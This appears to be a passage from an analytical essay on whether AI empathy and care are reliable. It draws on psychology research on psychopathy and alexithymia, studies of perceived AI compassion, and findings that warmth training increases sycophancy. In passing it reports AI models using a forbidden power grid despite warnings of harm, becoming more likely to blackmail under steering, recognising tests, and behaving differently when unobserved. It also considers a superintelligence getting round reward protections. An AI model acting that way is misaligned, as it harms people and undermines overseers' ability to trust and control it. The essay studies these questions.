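Even if Seth is right and no digital computer will ever feel anything, Hinton's plan could still work, because people's safety depends on what an AI does. IBTimes UK notes that a system without consciousness could still cause serious harm, and the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith told Nautilus that AI agents can be extraordinarily capable without the beginnings of an inner life. By the same reasoning, an unfeeling system could protect people if it was motivated strongly enough to do so.

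Care that the AI doesn't feel might even be preferable. Seth thinks that deliberately creating conscious machines would be an ethical disaster, since they could suffer, and that giving them rights would make them harder to shut down. If an AI mother were conscious, people would have designed a conscious being to put them first for as long as it existed. Dagens' *Could advanced AI ever experience consciousness?* describes a proposal by William MacAskill and Lucius Caviola to let an AI end a conversation that repeatedly distresses it. That would be a decent way to treat a being that might have feelings, but Hinton's idea would not work well if the AI mother could leave whenever people upset it.

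Defenders of felt care can reply that nothing keeps an unfelt motive from changing. A mother cannot decide that her child's crying will stop bothering her, whereas a program's concern for people may be only a number that further training, or the program itself, could change. *What can we learn from parent-child alignment for AI* raises a similar worry about instilling the motive. If developers train an AI only on its observed behaviour, they will probably get one that only acts as though it cares, because far more possible systems behave well under observation than have the motive to do so.

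This reply is right that the mother has feelings and the program may not, but her feelings may not be what keeps her care stable. The baby's crying keeps bothering her because it acts on circuits that she cannot rewire by choice. Engineers could try to build a similar signal that interrupts the AI's other tasks and that the AI cannot switch off. They could start by putting the reward function in protected hardware, but the AI might still learn the wrong goal from it, and a superintelligent system might get around the protection.

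Feeling is not a very secure anchor for care in people either. Carers can burn out, and depression can dull a parent's response to their own child. Outside interference can also change a living animal's behaviour: a light in the brain was enough to turn male mice from attacking pups to grooming them. So although a small push towards desperation made blackmail much more common in the steering experiments on Claude, this does not by itself show that machine motives are unusually easy to change.

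## Whether simulated empathy can be relied on

Before engineers could protect an AI's concern for people, they would have to know whether it had any. A care robot that interrupts its rounds to help a patient who has fallen may care about the patient, or it may have learned that its operators approve of helping. A simple model shows why ordinary good behaviour does not separate the two. Suppose the robot helps whenever

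$$wB + S > C.$$

In this model, a robot helps a fallen patient if $wB + S > C$, where $B$ is how much the patient benefits, $w$ is the weight the robot gives that benefit for its own sake, $S$ is what the robot gains from being seen to help, and $C$ is what it loses by helping. If $B$ is 10 and $C$ is 4, a robot with $w = 0.2$ and $S = 3$ helps because its total is 5. A robot with $w = 0.5$ and $S = 0$ has the same total and also helps. When the ward's cameras are off at night, the first robot's $S$ drops to 0 and its total falls to 2, so it no longer helps.

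Reliable concern would have to pass four tests:

1. Cost: the AI still helps when helping uses up something it needs or sets back its other goals.
2. Observation: it still helps when it believes that nobody will find out.
3. Unfamiliarity: it still helps people unlike those it has met, in situations unlike its training. Here it might misjudge $B$, or give strangers a lower $w$.
4. Power and change: it still helps once it no longer needs people's cooperation, and after further training or its own edits could have altered $w$.

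Passing one test is weak evidence that empathy will pass the others. Many parents would give up almost anything for their own child, even when no one is watching, but would do very little for a stranger's child.

### The comparison with sociopaths

In *Preventing antisocial robots*, Christov-Moore, Reggente and colleagues (2023) argue that the usual approach to artificial empathy encourages sociopathic behaviour. Engineers teach machines to recognise feelings and respond with suitable words or expressions, but leave out affect. Such a machine can tell that someone is suffering, but the suffering is not bad for the machine. Christov-Moore and colleagues fear that increasingly powerful AI of this kind would make harmful, irreversible decisions, so they call for vulnerable AI.

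The comparison assumes that sociopaths read other people's feelings well but do not share them. Researchers mostly study this as psychopathy, a pattern of callousness, dishonesty and impulsiveness, and their results are mixed. *Dissociating cognitive and affective empathy across psychopathy dimensions* describes an old "emotion paradox", in which highly psychopathic people understand emotional information but do not use it to guide their behaviour, and cites meta-analyses that support this view. But *Understanding empathy deficits and emotion dysregulation in psychopathy* cites two other meta-analyses that found deficits in both cognitive and affective empathy, with the affective deficit only slightly larger. *Facial emotion recognition, empathy & psychopathic traits* cites Larsen and colleagues, who found no consistent evidence of any empathy deficit across samples.

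A brain-imaging experiment published by Meffert and colleagues in 2013, and described in *Cognitive Empathy in Subtypes of Antisocial Individuals*, suggests one reason for the disagreement. The researchers compared 18 psychopathic offenders with 26 other people. Participants watched films of hands in emotional interactions, such as one hand hurting another, then watched again with instructions to feel what the people in the films were feeling. Finally, they experienced similar touches and slaps themselves. When the offenders simply watched, they showed less activity than the others in the brain regions that responded when they were touched or slapped themselves. Most of this difference disappeared when the researchers told them to empathise.

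Behavioural studies show a similar pattern. According to *Rational, emotional, or both?*, people with strong psychopathic traits do about as well as others on tasks that explicitly require taking someone's perspective, but considerably worse on tasks that don't. So at least some of them seem able to empathise but rarely do so unprompted.

If that is right, asking an AI to consider someone's feelings reveals very little about whether it is concerned for them. Meffert's offenders might have passed such a test. A better test would give a scheduling program an ordinary job, such as filling night shifts at a hospital, and mention in passing that one nurse's husband has just died. The program would pass only if it took her situation into account without being asked.

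As with other scans of empathy, overlapping brain activity does not prove that the offenders shared the feeling. The difference between spontaneous and instructed responses may also not be specific to psychopathy. Keysers, Meffert and Gazzola (2014), in *Reply*, discuss data that suggest a similar difference in autism, and autistic people are not generally callous.

### Acting well with little affective empathy

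*Facial emotion recognition, empathy & psychopathic traits* notes that autistic people often have intact affective empathy and reduced cognitive empathy, the reverse of the machine in Christov-Moore's argument. Many autistic people have difficulty with empathy and treat others well, but this does not make them a counterexample to the argument.

Alexithymia, a difficulty in identifying and describing one's own feelings, is a better comparison. It often occurs with autism, so studies that don't measure both can confuse them. In *Alexithymic But Not Autistic Traits Impair Prosocial Behavior*, healthy volunteers decided how to divide resources between themselves and others. Those with stronger autistic traits were as generous as anyone else, but those with stronger alexithymic traits were less generous. *Reduced empathic concern leads to utilitarian moral judgments in trait alexithymia* found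 that people with alexithymia were also more willing to say they would personally harm someone for the greater good, apparently because they felt less concern.

These results give Christov-Moore and colleagues some support, since people with poor access to their own feelings seem to care somewhat less about others. But the results are correlations, and they show reduced generosity rather than none. Many philosophers would also defend harming one person to save several, so the second result doesn't clearly show a moral failing.

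Psychopathy involves much more than low empathy. Sonne and Gash (2018), in *Psychopathy to Altruism*, list chronic lying, aggression, recklessness and poor planning among the traits of criminal psychopaths. The psychologist Paul Bloom sees no evidence that a lack of empathy causes their bad behaviour. The philosophers Persson and Savulescu (2017), in *The Moral Importance of Reflective Empathy*, answer that psychopaths are also unconcerned about their own future. Someone who is aggressive and vain, and who cares neither about others nor about being punished later, has little to restrain him.

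That answer partly supports the case for artificial vulnerability, because a machine with nothing at stake would not fear punishment either. But it also assumes that concern and fear hold back motives such as aggression or vanity, which a machine may not have. The comparison is a good reason to test an AI's concern, but it does not show that only a vulnerable machine could pass the test.

### How compassionate AI seems

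Most studies of AI empathy ask people how empathic its replies seem. *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* (Ovsyannikova, Oldemburgo de Mello and Inzlicht, 2025) reports four experiments with 556 people. Participants read short accounts of good and bad experiences, each with one reply from GPT-4 and one from a person, and rated the compassion of each reply from 1 to 5. In the first experiment, the AI's replies averaged 4.08 and the human replies 3.50, although the researchers had picked the human writers for their empathic replies.

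In the next two experiments, some participants knew who had written each reply and others did not. The table shows the AI's lead in points.

| Human writers | Authors hidden | Authors labelled |
|---|---|---|
| People selected for empathic replies | 0.65 | 0.27 |
| Trained crisis-line volunteers | 0.83 | 0.38 |

The labels cut the AI's lead by more than half. In a fourth experiment, with every reply labelled, the AI led the crisis volunteers by 0.50. However, there were only five volunteers, and they were trained to talk to callers by phone. The people rating the replies also had not had the experiences themselves.

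Professionals have reached similar judgements. In *Artificial intelligence vs. human expert*, 43 licensed mental health clinicians compared AI advice with experts' advice from a newspaper column, without knowing which was which. They rated the AI's advice higher on emotional empathy (3.45 to 3.05), but not significantly higher on scientific quality. A 2026 review, *Impact of Large Language Model–Based AI Tools on Physician-Patient Communication*, covers eight studies that measured empathy. AI replies generally matched or beat doctors' replies, though one study found no significant difference.

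*People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* (Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht, 2026) reports four studies. In most of them, participants imagined themselves in situations such as finding that their father had died, then chose whether to read a reply from a person or from GPT-4o. They chose the person 57% to 62% of the time, according to *The AI empathy paradox*, an article on Inzlicht's website. Yet they rated the AI's replies as better and said these made them feel more heard. Participants rated only the replies they had chosen, so many of the AI's good ratings may have come from people who already liked AI. *AI-Generated Empathy*, a review of this research, also reports that people rate AI-written text higher, rate text lower when they believe an AI wrote it, and still prefer human empathy.

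All of this evidence is about expressed empathy. The AI gave up nothing to write the replies, and it wrote them for people who were about to judge them, so the ratings don't show whether it would pass any of the four tests. GPT-4 and GPT-4o are old models, but more compassionate replies from a newer model wouldn't show this either.

Raters may even have given the AI higher scores for agreeing with people, which is sometimes a fault. In their fourth experiment, Ovsyannikova and colleagues also asked raters how validating each reply was, and counted agreeing with the person as part of validation. The AI scored 3.54 and the crisis volunteers 3.24. Agreement can comfort a woman who says her grief is exhausting, but it is harmful if she says her medicine is poison.

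### Warmth at the expense of truth

Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher tested the effects of training for warmth in *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), the final version of which was published in Nature in April 2026 as *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*. They collected 1,617 real conversations between people and chatbots and rewrote the chatbots' replies to sound warmer while aiming to keep the content the same. They then trained five models, ranging from one with 8 billion parameters to GPT-4o, on the rewritten replies.

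The researchers asked the original and warm models questions about medicine, general knowledge, common misconceptions and conspiracy theories, all with checkable answers. They also added remarks to the questions in which the user said, for example, that they felt down or believed a wrong answer. The table shows how much higher the warm models' error rate was.

| Question | Extra errors, in percentage points |
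|---|---|
| As originally written | 7.4 |
| User admires or defers to the model | 5.2 |
| User is sad | 11.9 |
| User states a false belief | 11 |
| User states a false belief and expresses emotion | 12.1 |

The average effect on plain questions was smaller than the increases of 10 to 30 points in the study's abstract suggest. It was still large compared with the original models' error rates, which ranged from 4% to 35%.

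Further checks make it likely that warmth itself caused the extra errors. Three models trained on cold, blunt versions of the same replies did about as well as the original models or better. The warm models refused harmful requests as often as before, and all but the smallest kept their general knowledge and mathematical ability. Simply instructing two of the models to be warm also increased errors, but less consistently.

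The warm models failed most when users were sad, which is when a concerned friend would take the most care. In one example from the study, a user who feels down about everything says that the Earth is flat, and the warm model sympathises and agrees. But Ibrahim and colleagues trained the models to sound warm, without measuring during training whether users were better off. The experiment is therefore strong evidence that a model can express empathy without being concerned for the user, but it tells us little about how an AI trained on people's welfare would behave.

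Later studies suggest the link between warmth and sycophancy is more complicated. *Too Nice to Tell the Truth* (2026) gave agreeable and disagreeable personas to 13 small open-weight models. Agreeable personas made some models more sycophantic, but had no effect or the opposite effect on others. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (November 2026) found that people's preference for agreeable answers in training data was mostly appropriate. It traced the pressure towards sycophancy during training to the scoring instructions given to the AI judge. Even without special training, models tend to take the user's side. The review *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (2026) describes a study in which 11 models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did.

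The best evidence on recent models comes from *FIGS* (Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues, 2026), which scored sycophancy and coldness separately. A simulated user talked to each of eight models over five exchanges, pressing for a particular answer or sharing something painful. In one scenario, a user worried about a performance review wants help to justify manipulating test data. A model counted as sycophantic if, for example, it gave in without new evidence, and as cold if it ignored or distorted what the user had shared or overrode the user's choices.

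With an ordinary prompt, the models were sycophantic in 26% to 64% of the relevant conversations. Seven of the eight were cold in 5.5% or fewer, but Grok 4.6, the least sycophantic model, was cold in 26%. Pulipaka and colleagues then told the models to put accuracy first. They also gave four of the models a third prompt that asked for both accuracy and proportionate warmth. The table gives the failure rates for two models.

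| Model and prompt | Sycophantic | Cold |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, ordinary | 27.4% | 0.9% |
| GPT-6 Astra, accuracy first | 3.1% | 15.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra, both | 8.2% | 0.9% or less |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, ordinary | 64.4% | 5.5% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, accuracy first | 7.4% | 41.8% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, both | 24.9% | 0.9% |

A model can be much more honest without becoming cold, although the accuracy prompt produced the least sycophancy. The combined prompt may work less well elsewhere, because the researchers wrote it to score well under their own rules and a single AI judge did all the scoring.

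Of the sycophantic failures, 94% came after the model's first reply. Apparently, a model that starts out correct can give in if the user keeps pushing. This is a mild version of the cost test, because the model has to disappoint the user to stay correct but loses nothing itself.

### Human empathy as a standard

Human empathy has its own failures. In *Against Empathy*, Bloom compares affective empathy to a spotlight that makes people care about whoever it falls on and neglect everyone else. He argues that it favours people who are nearby, attractive or similar to oneself, favours short-term relief over long-term good, and does not reflect how many people are affected. It can also fuel violence, as when anger on behalf of one victim makes people cruel to someone else. Bloom would rely on reason and a more detached compassion instead.

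The philosopher Jesse Prinz makes similar complaints. He cites an experiment in which most people who read about a woman waiting for medical treatment then moved her ahead of others who needed it more. He would base morality on anger and guilt about types of action, such as theft and torture. He would have people avoid thinking about particular victims, because any such focus can introduce bias.

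Prinz also claims that empathy does not motivate people very strongly. Persson and Savulescu point out that this fits badly with his other complaints, since empathy could hardly produce favouritism without motivating anyone. They agree with both critics about the biases but want to correct empathy rather than abandon it. They define empathy as imagining what another person feels, which people can do deliberately as well as automatically. Someone repelled by a dirty, disfigured man can recognise that his appearance does not make his pain matter less, and then try to imagine that pain.

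They have two further replies:

- Compassion and concern have the same biases as empathy, and Persson and Savulescu think this is because empathy produces them. If so, getting rid of empathy might get rid of concern too. But attention or attachment could bias all three without empathy being the source.
- Anger is no more trustworthy than empathy. Adults have taught children to feel outrage at people who work on Sundays, and explaining why that is not wrong means asking whether it hurts anyone.

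Meffert's experiment raises a problem for relying on deliberate empathy. The offenders could empathise when told to, but apparently did not do so unprompted. Persson and Savulescu accept that a person needs some motive to make the effort, and they expect weak automatic empathy to supply it. A machine with no concern at all for people would lack that motive, however well it could imagine their feelings.

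A machine with some concern for others could correct the biases of human empathy more thoroughly than people can. Persson and Savulescu suggest imagining one member of a large group and reminding oneself that all the others suffer just as much, but they admit that this never makes anyone care in proportion to the numbers. A program can add up the benefits to eight children and give each child the same weight, but it would lose this advantage if it faithfully copied human empathy.

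Power may weaken human concern as well. Some laboratory experiments have found that people who feel powerful pay less attention to others' points of view, but feeling powerful for a few minutes is different from holding power for years. In their account of fairness, Persson and Savulescu note that people tend to repay help with help and harm with harm, which gives anyone who depends on others a reason to treat them well. Lasting power could remove that reason, because a ruler whom nobody can punish is left with only concern for others as a motive to treat them well.

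It is hard to tell from powerful people how much concern for others usually survives gaining power. Sonne and Gash say that "successful" psychopaths range from con artists to leading statesmen, but power may attract callous people rather than make them callous. Doing well can also make people kinder. Prinz cites experiments in which people who had just found a dime in a phone booth were much more likely to help a passer-by pick up dropped papers. A superintelligent AI would be more secure than any ruler, so even good evidence about human rulers might not apply to it.

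### Drives, character and principles

Developers could try to make an AI reliable in three ways. They could give it something like an innate drive by including people's welfare in its reward function, as in Byrnes's proposal and the coupled agents. They could train a caring character through examples and feedback, as companies do with chatbots. Or they could give it explicit principles, such as always putting accuracy first. The table shows how far the experiments on each approach address the four tests.

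| Test | Innate-style drive | Trained character | Explicit principles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | Coupled agents share food, but Sanyal's stopped rescuing partners when moving and living used more energy | With energy scarce, some language models shared it and others attacked | Some models used a forbidden power grid despite a warning that this would harm people |
| Observation | Not tested | Claude often recognised the blackmail scenario as a test | Not tested |
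| Unfamiliarity | A coupling strength that worked in one setting failed in another | Warm models did worst with sad users | An accuracy rule worked across six areas of life but made models colder |
| Power and change | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested |

The last two columns overlap because language models given a rule also have a trained character. Researchers have mostly studied cost and unfamiliarity, usually in simple simulated worlds or in conversation.

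In theory, an empathic drive's main strength should be that it works even when nobody is watching. When an agent's reward is coupled to its partner's need, the coupling doesn't depend on observation, whereas character training depends on outputs that somebody sees and scores. But a drive can misfire in unfamiliar situations, as Byrnes's sympathy reward might.

Principles are better suited to unfamiliar people, because a rule can cover everyone without requiring the AI to find them appealing. But a principle provides little motivation to follow it. Persson and Savulescu concede that people may design the fairest policies without empathy, but doubt they would stick to them without it. They compare this to choosing a small pain today over a much larger one next week, which is easy to recommend but hard to do. An AI need not have human weakness of will, but it still needs something that makes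 it follow a principle when another goal conflicts with it.

Combining approaches therefore seems more promising than relying on any one. A drive would supply the motive, and principles would settle whose welfare counts and when to respect a person's refusal. Similarly, Bloom says that if he could design a child, he would be wary of removing empathy but would make sure that reason could direct and override it.

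None of the three has an obvious advantage on power and change. An agent might edit a drive, and further training can reshape a character. Principles that are only instructions can be even easier to change. In Pulipaka's experiment, a different prompt reduced Gemini's sycophancy from 64% to 7%, and whoever controlled the prompt could have reversed the change just as easily.

Researchers could base the missing observation test on the model at the start of this section. They would raise the cost of helping until the AI stopped, once when it knew people were watching and once when it believed they were not. The first robot would stop at a cost of 5 when watched and 2 when not, so its $w$ is 2 divided by 10, or 0.2. The second robot would stop at 5 both times, so its $w$ is 0.5.

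The method works only if the AI believes it is alone. If the first robot thinks there is a 50% chance of a hidden camera, half of its $S$ still counts, and it stops at a cost of 3.5. The researchers would then estimate its $w$ as 0.35, almost twice the true value. This error could be largest for capable models, which matter most, because they are often good at recognising tests.

Researchers could try the power test on a small scale by letting a simulated agent edit its own $w$, or by making its partner useless to it halfway through. They could then measure again how much the agent would give up to help its partner. The results might not carry over to an AI with real power over people, and if developers gave an AI such power to find out, they might be unable to take it back.
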